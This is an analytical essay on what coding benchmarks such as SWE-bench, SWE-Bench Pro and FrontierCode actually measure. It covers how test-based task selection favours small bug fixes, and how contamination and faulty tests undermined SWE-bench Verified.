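**Requirements.** This category covers working out what somebody wants when the text leaves it open, not just reading a specification. FrontierCode's descriptions are deliberately short, so the agent has to infer the maintainer's intent. SWE Atlas includes underspecified tasks. The issues behind Multilingual and Multimodal were written by users for developers, who can ask questions. SWE-Bench Pro has a dash because its prompts are about three times as long as FrontierCode's. Vibe Code Bench also has a dash, because its specification is finished before the model starts.

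**Design.** A large change or a whole application forces a system to choose a structure. The fixes in Multilingual and Multimodal are probably too small to require that choice, if they resemble those in SWE-bench. FrontierCode comes closest to a "scored" rating for design because its language-model judge can check whether a patch follows an architectural pattern. But the maintainer chose the pattern, so the judge rewards following a design more than making one.

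**New code and bug fixing.** Multilingual has both marks because an issue can request a feature as well as report a bug. SWE-Bench Pro has both because its own data distinguish enhancements from bug fixes. Multimodal has only the bug-fixing mark, based on the study's inferred label, but a few feature requests among its tasks would earn it the other mark too. Terminal-Bench is marked "needed" for bug fixing because an agent working in a terminal will often have to get a broken program running before it can continue.

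**Refactoring.** The mark for FrontierCode is based on an example from Lu and colleagues. The agent has to replace warning messages throughout a C++ project with calls to one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program printed the same text either way, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would have split the message between two places. FrontierSWE's performance tasks also involve reorganising code, but their mark is "needed" because the grader measures the result and not how the code is organised.

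**Test writing.** FrontierCode runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that always fails would pass this check, but presumably not the project's other checks. Seven of the benchmarks have dashes in this row because they do not penalize a patch for lacking new tests, which maintainers would consider necessary.

**Code comprehension.** Almost every task in an existing project requires the model to understand the code, but only SWE Atlas grades the model's explanation of it.

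**Review and documentation.** FrontierCode judges the model's work by a reviewer's standards but has no tasks in which the model reviews someone else's work. The answers in SWE Atlas resemble documentation, but each answers a single question and doesn't become part of the project.

**Configuration and deployment.** This row contains the least certain "scored" in the table. According to Berndt and colleagues, Terminal-Bench's tasks go beyond coding in software projects, and a command-line session can end with a correctly installed or configured program. That still falls short of releasing software to users. FrontierCode's C++ example needs a change to the build configuration before the new tests will run, and an application in Vibe Code Bench has to start before anyone can use it.

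### What is crowded and what is empty

Seventeen of the 99 cells are marked "scored", and 11 of those are for new code or bug fixing. No benchmark scores requirements, design, review, documentation or operation. Judging the doubtful cells differently would change a few marks, most likely in design, but it would not fill the rows for review, documentation and operation, where no benchmark is marked even "needed".

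More benchmarks don't necessarily mean wider coverage. The seven benchmarks in the Opus 5.5 report together have "scored" in five rows, while the four in the GPT-6 Astra report have it in six. SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWE-Bench Pro add languages and projects to the Opus 5.5 report but no new rows, because FrontierCode and others already cover new code and bug fixing. Gemini 4 Argon's four benchmarks have "scored" in only two rows: new code, and configuration and deployment.

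The refactoring and test-writing rows are weaker than they look. The study lists only the question-answering part of SWE Atlas as appearing in the GPT-6 Astra report, probably through the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, a composite score in OpenAI's table. No public claim in any of the three reports therefore rests on the benchmark's refactoring or test-writing sections. That leaves FrontierCode, which combines everything into one number, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 64.5% doesn't show whether the model wrote good tests.

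OpenAI's table includes a set of internal database migration tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 42.7%. The IEEE Computer Society counts data migration as operations work, so these tasks may fill some of the empty part of the grid, but they are OpenAI's own and the announcement doesn't describe them.

The nine nevertheless differ greatly from the benchmarks in use in 2024. They cover six rows of the table, while HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, two of the best-known benchmarks at the time, would together have covered two, new code and bug fixing. Neither of those is among the nine, and none of the nine tests the completion of single functions.

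The origin of the tasks has changed as well. Only SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWE-Bench Pro clearly continue SWE-bench's method of collecting old issues and their fixes. Experts wrote the tasks for DeepSWE, FrontierCode and SWE Atlas. The tasks are also no longer all in Python. *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, counts 35 DeepSWE tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and five each in JavaScript and Rust.

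Much of this effort has gone into preventing contamination. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to any run in which the agent looked up a solution online. DeepSWE's agents have no internet access. These are good defences, but they protect only the scores in the rows that already have marks.

### How far the study goes

Berndt and colleagues call their study preliminary. They inferred six of the eight labels themselves, so a mismatch between a label and its tasks may come partly from their inference. They published the passages behind each label, which lets others check the labels. They recorded what the benchmarks report but did not systematically audit how the makers validated them, and they warn that a procedure missing from their account may still exist. They conclude that there are possible threats to validity,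 but they do not call any of the nine benchmarks invalid.

The sample also covers only three companies' choices over a few weeks, and those choices change quickly. Google DeepMind's November table already includes another coding benchmark, SWE-sweep, on which none of the four models with a score reached 10%.

The study also examines what information the benchmarks publish about individual tasks. It could not include FrontierSWE or FrontierCode, whose data is private, so it covers the other seven. Six of these name the project each task comes from, but only four give the programming language and only two give the difficulty. Earlier research had found that agents do worse in larger repositories and on more complex fixes. Most of the seven benchmarks don't publish the labels needed to tell whether a ten-point rise in a model's pass rate came from solving hard tasks or from failing fewer easy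 ones.

Benchmark developers can reasonably reply that a test with a narrow, declared scope is not to blame when others read it broadly. Nobody would fault SWE-bench Multimodal for omitting deployment. Terminal-Bench is named after the setting it tests, and it was Google that described an earlier version as "agentic terminal coding" in its July results. Even DeepSWE, which explicitly aims to measure software engineering, specifies long pieces of implementation in existing projects. On this view, the fault lies with whoever uses a few such scores to call a model "the best model for software engineering". The companies could answer that they have other evidence. Anthropic, for example, describes a tester who used Opus 5.5 to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, work that it says would have taken a team weeks. That is closer to large-scale maintenance than most of the nine benchmarks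 get, but it is one customer's account, with no failures reported for comparison.

The reply is right about benchmarks that declare a scope, and Berndt and colleagues largely agree, since they want readers to interpret each score in terms of the tasks behind it. It is weaker for the six benchmarks whose target the researchers had to infer. If the makers don't say what a benchmark is meant to measure, readers can't judge whether its tasks are a fair sample, and can hardly be accused of going beyond its stated purpose. Some makers also encourage the broad reading. Lu and colleagues recommend FrontierCode for evaluating the "production readiness" of models, although it doesn't score deployment or operation, which make up production.

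## SWE-bench: how requiring tests selects code-only changes

SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWE-Bench Pro all use a method from 2023. It takes old pull requests that came with tests and uses those tests to grade new attempts at the same problem. The method produced thousands of realistic tasks that nobody had to write or mark by hand, but it also limited nearly all of them to code-only changes, meaning changes judged solely by how the source code behaves when run. This category excludes documentation, configuration, build and deployment work.

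### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started from the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, because popular projects tend to have clear rules for contributors and thorough tests. They also checked that each project's licence allowed free use. The benchmark draws on 12 projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the algebra library SymPy. Choosing from popular Python packages already leaves out private company code, little-used projects and other programming languages.

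The 12 projects had 93,139 pull requests between them. To become a candidate task, a pull request had to meet three conditions:

1. A maintainer had merged it. This removes rejected and abandoned work.
2. It resolved an issue. A program searched the title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". This removes changes for which nobody had opened an issue, which probably include a lot of tidying, routine updates and maintainers' own plans.
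3. It edited a test file, which the program recognized by a word such as "test" or "testing" in the file's path. This removes changes whose authors had nothing to test, or didn't bother.

Only 11,407 pull requests (12%) met all three conditions. Jimenez and colleagues don't give a count for each condition, but *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) does for a much larger pool of 29.5 million GitHub pull requests. Requiring changes to tests removed almost 21 million of these, leaving 29%. Only 9% of the remaining pull requests were also linked to an issue.

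Jimenez and colleagues then ran the candidates. They built an environment by hand for each release of each project, installed the old code, added the pull request's tests and ran them. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. About half of the candidates failed to install or run. Two checks on the results removed more than half of the remainder:

- If the tests failed on the old code because they called a function or class that didn't exist yet, the task was out. A model would have had no way of guessing the name.
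- If no test went from failing to passing, the task was out, because nothing would distinguish a solution from doing nothing.

That left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original pool.

The check for missing names tends to exclude pull requests that add new features. The library's pull request for text reminders would have met the first three conditions, since a maintainer merged it, it resolved an issue and it included tests. But those tests run a nightly job that didn't exist before, so on the old code they would stop with an error about a missing name, and SWE-bench would discard the task.

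The filters also changed the mix of projects, although none of them mentions any project:

| Stage | Pull requests or tasks | Share from Django |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 93,139 | 18% |
| Merged, linked to an issue and editing tests | 11,407 | 25% |
| Running, with a fail-to-pass test | 2,294 | 37% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | nearly half |

Django and matplotlib had almost the same number of pull requests, but Django supplied 850 tasks and matplotlib only 184. A project whose habits suit the filters therefore counts for much more in every model's score.

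### From 2,294 tasks to 500

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They objected to 38.3% of the tasks because the issue was too vague and to 61.1% because the tests might reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults.

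Removing vague issues is fair to the models, which can't ask anyone what an issue means, but it also removes the little requirements work the benchmark had. The developers would have rejected "Please remind people before books are due" as too vague, although it is a normal request from a library.

The check removed a larger share of long tasks than short ones. The developers estimated that 22% of the sample would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI then kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 of the final 500 are that long. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that about 12% of the long tasks were kept, compared with 37% of the short ones. This is probably because longer tasks are more likely to contain an unclear sentence or an unfair test.

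Brand and Denain break down the 500 tasks by estimated time:

| Estimated time for an engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

About 90% of the tasks should therefore take under an hour, though the estimates may be low. When METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had engineers attempt four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the table, and the number of lines changed also suggests that most tasks are small. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings.

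### The selection arithmetic

Filters like these can turn a varied pool of pull requests into a benchmark of bug fixes. Suppose some projects have 1,000 pull requests, each of a single kind, and some kinds pass the filters more often than others.

| Kind of change | Pull requests | Survival rate | Tasks | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 310 | 20% | 62 | 80% |
| Features | 280 | 5% | 14 | 18% |
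| Refactorings | 150 | 1% | 1.5 | 2% |
| Documentation | 140 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Configuration | 120 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 7.75% | 77.5 | 100% |

In general, the share of each kind is

share of a kind = (its pull requests × its survival rate) ÷ (total surviving tasks)

which for fixes is 62 ÷ 77.5, or 80%. Fixes were 31% of the pool. Documentation and configuration together were 26% of it, and they have disappeared.

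The rates are made up, but their order has good reasons behind it. Bug fixes suit the filters almost perfectly, because someone reports a fault and the engineer writes a test that fails until the fault is fixed. Features often come with tests too, but many of those tests call something by name that the feature itself adds.

A pure refactoring doesn't change the program's behavior, so a test of that behavior passes before and after. If an engineer splits the library's nightly job into two functions, members still get one message at ten o'clock, and the old tests still pass. Even a very good refactoring therefore has no fail-to-pass test. A refactoring can occasionally pass SWE-bench's filter because it also changes something that tests can detect, such as a warning or an error message.

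Documentation changes are even less likely to be selected, because no ordinary unit test fails when the manual doesn't explain the ten o'clock rule. Deployment changes usually take effect on servers that the project's tests don't run on.

Only the ratios between the survival rates affect the mix. If every rate halved, the benchmark would be half the size and fixes would still be 80% of it. The rate for features matters most. If it doubled to 10%, the share of fixes would fall to 68%, while tripling the rate for refactorings would only lower that share to 77%.

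### What people and agents submit

The invented pool is loosely based on real data. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 567 that the same people had made in the same projects without it. The researchers read a sample of the merged pull requests and labelled the purposes of each.

| Purpose | Agent pull requests (213) | Human pull requests (221) |
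|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| New feature | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Refactoring | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Documentation | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Build configuration | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Code style | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Automated checks and release workflows | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Performance | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Housekeeping | 3.8% | 10.4% |

A pull request can have several purposes, so the columns add up to more than 100% (157% and 116%). About 40% of the agent pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human ones.

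Bug fixes are the most common purpose in both columns, so SWE-bench does test something that people need. But fixes make up 87% of SWE-bench Verified and only about 31% of either column. Refactoring, documentation and tests are all more common in the agent column, which means that people turn to the agent relatively often for work that the benchmark mostly omits. (Everyone in the study had chosen to use Claude Code, so even the human column may not be typical of programmers in general.)

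We can run the arithmetic backwards to estimate how strong the selection would have to be. If the pool behind SWE-bench Verified had the same mix as the invented one, a fix must have been about nine times as likely as a feature, and ten times as likely as a refactoring, to be selected. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the mix of the real pool.

Data on agents suggest that the test-file condition does not fully explain this. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, counted how often pull requests from five coding agents touched a test file in projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. Depending on the agent, 27% to 46% of fixes touched one, as did 30% to 58% of features and 1% to 13% of documentation changes. Four of the five agents touched tests more often for features than for fixes.

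Requiring tests removes nearly all documentation changes, but it doesn't obviously favor fixes over features. Later steps probably do that more, especially the check for missing names. The human review for Verified may also favor fixes. In the original SWE-bench, the projects' own issue labels for bugs and regressions (things that used to work) outnumber those for features by about three to one. In Verified, the ratio of fixes to features is almost ten to one, though the two classifications used different methods.

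The issue requirement and the later human check are also more likely explanations for the small size of SWE-bench tasks than the test requirement. Brand and Denain argue that keeping only merged pull requests with test changes "heavily favors small, isolated bugs". But in the data from Haque and colleagues, pull requests with tests were larger for every agent. For GitHub Copilot, the median was 323 changed lines with tests and 49 without, a bigger difference than the test code alone would explain. Among pull requests with tests, those linked to an issue had a smaller median than the whole group for all five agents. These data cover pull requests by agents, so the conclusion depends on human pull requests following the same pattern.

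The test condition still removes a lot of ordinary code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,387 agent pull requests in Java and Python that changed the program's own code, and 50.4% of them included no test changes. Maintainers merged 3,038 of the 4,387, and 56% of those merged had no test changes. A benchmark built from these projects the way SWE-bench was would lose more than half of the accepted code changes at this one step, including many fixes and features.

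That share may change over time and differ between projects. Haque and colleagues found that the proportion of agent pull requests touching tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. The established projects in SWE-bench may also expect tests more consistently than a typical GitHub project.

### Parts of a change that go unscored

Selection determines which changes become tasks. Separately, the tests may score only part of the work in the changes selected.

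SWE-bench splits each original pull request by file path. Files with a word like "test" in their path go into the hidden test patch, and everything else goes into the gold patch. A gold patch can therefore include a new manual page, a changed setting or an upgrade script along with the code. But scoring only runs the tests, so a model that leaves out the manual page gets the same score as one that includes it.

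*Beyond Surface Metrics* (Eun, 2026) describes a SWE-Bench Pro task that changes how users of NodeBB, a program for running web forums, control who may send them messages. The task asks for a script to convert existing users' settings to the new format, and the original developer's patch included a 44-line script to do this. But the tests Eun inspected create new users whose settings are already in the new format, and none of them runs the conversion. A patch without the script could pass those tests, but on a live forum it could lose the settings of everyone who had restricted their messages. Eun read the tests but did not run such a patch.

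The pass-to-pass tests also have limited coverage, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, not the project's whole suite. Brand and Denain cite research in which some passing patches broke other tests when the whole suite ran.

Even a project's full test suite can miss the lines that changed. Dipongkor and colleagues ran the existing tests for 1,664 merged Python pull requests written by AI agents. In 65% of them, the tests didn't execute any of the changed lines. The agents' own tests raised coverage somewhat, but error-handling lines remained especially poorly tested. Coverage is likely to be better in the 12 projects SWE-bench uses than in the ordinary projects in this study.

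Nor do the tests reward an engineer for thinking ahead. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that many gold patches improve the structure of the code and prevent future problems, while the models of 2023 tended to solve the exact problem and stop. On tasks where Claude 2 produced a usable patch, it added or removed about 6 lines on average, and the human authors about 18. If both versions pass, they get the same score. (Some of the extra human lines may of course have been unnecessary.)

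### Context left out of the task

A model working on a SWE-bench task also has less information than the original engineer had. Jimenez and colleagues removed issue comments written after work on the pull request began, because those comments might give away the solution. They put useful suggestions from earlier comments in a separate "hints" field, which they didn't use in their experiments.

These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they also remove the conversation in which engineers settle what a change should do. The model can't ask questions of the person who reported the issue or hear from a maintainer who would prefer another approach. It also doesn't have to set up the project, because the researchers have already installed it and found out which versions of other software it needs.

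Missing context can make a task harder than the original job, as in the scikit-learn example, where the test requires the exact wording of a warning agreed in a later discussion. But selection mostly made the tasks smaller and clearer than engineering work in general. Missing context can therefore lower a score and selection can raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

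These problems also need different remedies. Improving the mix of tasks would not make the NodeBB tests run the conversion script, and improving the tests would not restore the documentation changes that the filters removed. Neither change would let a model ask about consent before it texts a library's members.

### The case for unit tests

Benchmark makers have good reason to accept these limits, because tests require little human work. Badertdinov and colleagues checked 583,809 candidate tasks, and building the environment for each took an average of 2.7 minutes of computer time. OpenAI's review of 1,699 tasks required more than 5,000 human judgements just to decide whether the tasks were fair. If people also had to mark every model's answers, few groups could afford to run the benchmark.

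Tests are also mostly repeatable. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each remaining task three times and dropped the 3% whose results changed. Such inconsistency is easy to detect and correct, whereas two human reviewers may disagree about a patch for good reasons.

Finally, the result of a well-made test is hard to dispute. Jimenez and colleagues give an example from Sphinx, a documentation generator. The issue was that a heading was wrongly formatted when a setting was on. A model found the right function but changed it to act as though the setting were always on. The patch looks plausible, and a tired reviewer might have approved it, but it failed an existing test that checks the output with the setting off.

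Requiring tests also improves the tasks, because a test specifies what a fix should achieve more precisely than many issue descriptions do.

These are strong arguments for running tests, but weaker arguments for relying on tests alone. Jimenez and colleagues themselves call tests alone "insufficient", because models' code could pass and still be less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's. Maintainers' behavior supports this view. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, 45% of the merged agent pull requests needed further changes before they were merged. Bug fixes were the most common change, appearing in 48% of these revised pull requests, but 29% had changes to documentation and 23% had changes to code style.

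Automated tests could close some of these gaps if projects wrote them. Another SWE-Bench Pro task is to add database backups to Navidrome, a music server. Eun found that the tests make a real backup, wipe the database, restore it and check that old backups are deleted, so they are a good way to score this operations work.

### Larger and multilingual successors

Newer benchmarks have changed the language and size of the tasks more than the method of selecting them. SWE-bench Multilingual still takes its tasks from GitHub issues and grades them with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) automates the collection of tasks on a much larger scale. It also requires a merged pull request that resolves an issue and edits test files, and it adds minimums for the project's size and following.

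The averages below show real growth in size. Those for the newer benchmarks come from a comparison in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), and those for SWE-bench come from Jimenez and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Starting point | Average lines changed | Average files | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Issue | 33 | 1.7 | Tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Issue | 107 | 4.1 | Tests |
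| FEA-Bench | Feature request | 129 | 2.6 | Tests |
| FeatureBench | Feature request | 790 | 15.7 | Tests |

FEA-Bench and FeatureBench do alter the selection, because their makers went looking for features. That corrects one of the largest distortions in the invented example, where features fell from 28% of the pool to 18% of the benchmark. It does nothing for documentation or deployment. (Liu and colleagues grade their own benchmark against a written list of requirements instead.)

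Refactoring also has its own benchmark, *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), with tasks in seven languages. It kept only 170 of 29,782 candidate tasks, or 0.6%. Experts reviewed each one, and the description had to specify the refactoring so fully that the tests would pass only if the model had carried it out. Tests can therefore grade some refactorings, but preparing the tasks takes a lot of labor. The benchmark is also limited to refactorings that somebody can describe exactly in advance, so it doesn't test whether a model can judge what needs reorganizing.

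Counting the kinds of work in a benchmark can overstate its coverage. Eun labelled 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and found deployment or migration work in 5.3% and process or documentation work in 3.4%. In SWE-EVO, whose 48 tasks follow projects through successive changes, the figures are 25% and 23%. Eun did the labelling alone, and a task can have several labels. Both benchmarks use fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests for grading, and these can miss such work. For example, the NodeBB conversion script is one of the deployment tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but the inspected tests don't check it.

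Badertdinov and colleagues loosened the filters the most. Their main collection has 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, and the median task changes 34 lines in three files. They also released more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests that weren't linked to any issue, and used a language model to write the missing descriptions. This added many tasks because the issue requirement had excluded so many pull requests. The collection is meant mainly for training models, and the researchers consider the extra tasks less reliable, though each one still needs a fail-to-pass test.

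The main collection also requires each project to run inside a single container, a restriction that SWE-bench's choice of Python packages made less visible. This rules out systems that need several services, outside databases or message queues. It would exclude the library's reminders, which depend on a loan database, a message queue and another company's texting service.

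## SWE-bench Verified: solutions the models had already seen

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and companies quoted its scores in their launch announcements for the next year and a half. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and every leading model OpenAI examined had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark a model had seen.

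### Questioning the models

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. To find out how widespread the exposure was, it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark.

GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. The model being tested had only what GPT-5 gave it. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 tried different prompts and built on what had worked. It could also write the first words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model graded how much the answer revealed beyond what was in the prompts, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the solution in the strong cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

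One example is django-11451. According to the issue, Django's login code queries the database even when there is no username. GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2 for the fix, giving it the task's ID and a fragment of that sentence. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote two lines that stop the login if the username or password is missing. The gold patch adds the same two lines, although GPT-5's prompt had not mentioned passwords.

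OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. Some Django sites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and the existing code looks for that value when the username is empty. GPT-5.2 put the new check before this step instead of after it, so its version would reject a valid user who supplied an email address. Gemini did better on django-11099, producing the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change from the ID alone.

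The third example is weaker evidence that the model had seen the solution. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code from astropy, an astronomy library. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the old code that every model receives with the task. Quoting them shows only that the model knew the project.

OpenAI didn't publish a count of the strong cases, so the probe showed that models from three companies had been exposed to some of the benchmark, but not how much.

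### A parameter the issue never names

Having seen the solution helps a model most when the issue leaves out something that the tests require. In django-14725, a user wants a way to stop a form for editing several database records from also creating new ones. The natural solution is an option that programmers can switch on. An engineer might reasonably call it "no_new_records", but Django's developers called it "edit_only". The hidden tests use that name, which isn't in the issue, so an otherwise correct solution with a different name would fail.

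GPT-5.2 chose the right parameter name, edit_only. In its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes while working, it recalled that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to implement it. The parameter did first appear in Django 4.1, and the chain of thought showed that the model knew about Django's release notes.

Suppose a model without prior exposure solves 90% of clearly described tasks but only 2% of tasks like this one, by lucky guesses. If exposure raises both figures to 95%, the model gains 5 percentage points on the clear tasks and 93 on the unclear ones. Such gains can matter near the top of the scale. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Memory may not explain the whole rise, because some of the 31 may have been good guesses and earlier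 models may also have solved a few of them.

Keeping the benchmark's own files out of the training data would not have prevented this. OpenAI recommends protecting such files with passwords and filtering out anything that contains a canary string, a unique marker that benchmark makers add for this purpose. But Django's developers have no reason to add a marker to their release notes, and a model trained without those notes would be worse at programming in Django.

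### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the problems they found. The percentages OpenAI reports correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 49 | 35.5% |
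| Tests too wide | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Any serious fault | 82 | 59.4% |

A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the solution. In pylint-4551, a user asks for type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds, to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws of Python programs. The original developer wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. If a solution has no function of that name, the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams. SWE-bench's filter for missing names should have removed this task but evidently missed it.

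A wide test checks for behavior that the task description doesn't ask for. The task sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that resolved three issues, all about a function that solves equations such as x⁵ = 289 modulo 17, where both sides must leave the same remainder when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, zero is a solution, but the function left it out. The task description covers only the missing zero, while the tests cover all three issues. Models often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

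A few tasks can fail even with a correct patch. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that two astropy tasks fail because of inconsistencies in their setup, and that some tasks from requests, a library for fetching web pages, fail whenever an outside website doesn't respond.

### How many tasks are faulty

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain estimated in a study for Epoch AI that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% isn't directly comparable, because it describes 138 tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them, and such a group is bound to contain a larger share of faulty tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

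Brand and Denain had also started from failures, examining 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 to be invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved, at the same rate, raises the estimate to 10%.

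That still leaves a gap between 10% and 16%. Leniency is unlikely to be the reason, since Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict. OpenAI audited more tasks and had at least six people look at each, and those reviewers may have noticed more. A wide test, for instance, is hard to recognize without comparing the issue with the original pull request.

Contamination makes this kind of estimate less reliable. Both audits looked for faulty tasks among those that models had failed, which assumes that a task is probably fair if a model can solve it. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were close to impossible without inside knowledge. If OpenAI had started from the tasks GPT-5.2 failed, rather than those o3 failed, it would probably have overlooked many of these.

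OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't rescore the models on just the sound ones, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard score come with audit results and a second score on any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner.

### Recalling the patch

Researchers have looked for several kinds of contamination, which call for different tests and different remedies. If the library's text reminders were a benchmark task, a model could have an unfair advantage in four ways:

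| Kind of contamination | What the model has seen |
|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | The patch that added the reminders |
| Familiarity with the repository | The rest of the library's code, so it knows where the loans are stored |
| Near-duplicate training data | Another library's code for doing the same thing |
| Solution in view | A fix pasted into the issue, or left in the repository's history |

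The simplest test for verbatim recall is to show a model the start of a passage and see whether it continues word for word. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave eight models the lines just before each change in a gold patch, but not the issue description. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. OpenAI's o3-mini did so on 11.7% of the Verified tasks and Claude 4 Opus on 31.6%. Some of these matches probably don't come from memory, since many gold patches are so short that a good programmer could guess a line from the code above it.

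*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) looked for repeated solutions instead. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions, with only the issue text. Song reasoned that a model would vary a solution it worked out in each session but repeat one it remembered. On django-11451 and django-11099, both from OpenAI's probe, all five patches were identical and very close to the gold patch, and each took about five seconds. The astropy task from the same probe produced five different solutions, none of which passed the tests, so Song cleared it of contamination.

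Nine tasks and one model are a small sample, and some of the results could have occurred even if the model had not seen the solutions. The fix for django-11099 changes the ending of two short patterns, so most good programmers would write nearly the same patch. Song also chose the three control tasks partly because most systems failed them, and harder tasks would produce more varied attempts even if no model had seen the solutions.

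*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how common recall is. Human experts divided each Verified issue into pieces, from general to specific, and revealed them to a model over several rounds. The model started with the task's ID and a few pieces, and never saw any code or tests. After each round, the experts compared its answer with the real solution and looked for correct details they hadn't disclosed. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, but that includes naming the right file or function, which a model can sometimes infer. Models revealed details of the patch or tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

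### Knowing the project

Familiarity with a project is harder to classify as cheating. Liang and colleagues gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 identified the right file on 76% of the Verified tasks. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, including numpy and pandas, the highest accuracy they report is 53%. When the researchers excluded issues that mention the file, o3 still scored 70% on Verified.

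An engineer who has worked on Django for years would also do well at this, and file names often resemble the words in an issue. The other seven projects may also have been harder to guess, which can't be ruled out because Liang and colleagues don't report how many files they contain. But the models also did worse on newer issues from the same 12 projects, which suggests that they remembered something specific to the benchmark's tasks.

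Public code doesn't always lead to this kind of recall. *Inquest* (2026) asked a model which files had changed in 1,000 fixes from other public projects, such as the data-streaming system Kafka. The model got none right when given only the issue's number in the tracker, and 1.6% right when also given the issue's title. It received less information than the models that read whole issues, so the figures are not directly comparable.

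Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the repositories to try to measure how much familiarity with them helps an agent. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the fix without changing the code's behavior. Django's QuerySet class, for example, might become LedgerSuite. Software then restored the original names in the agent's work for testing.

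| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

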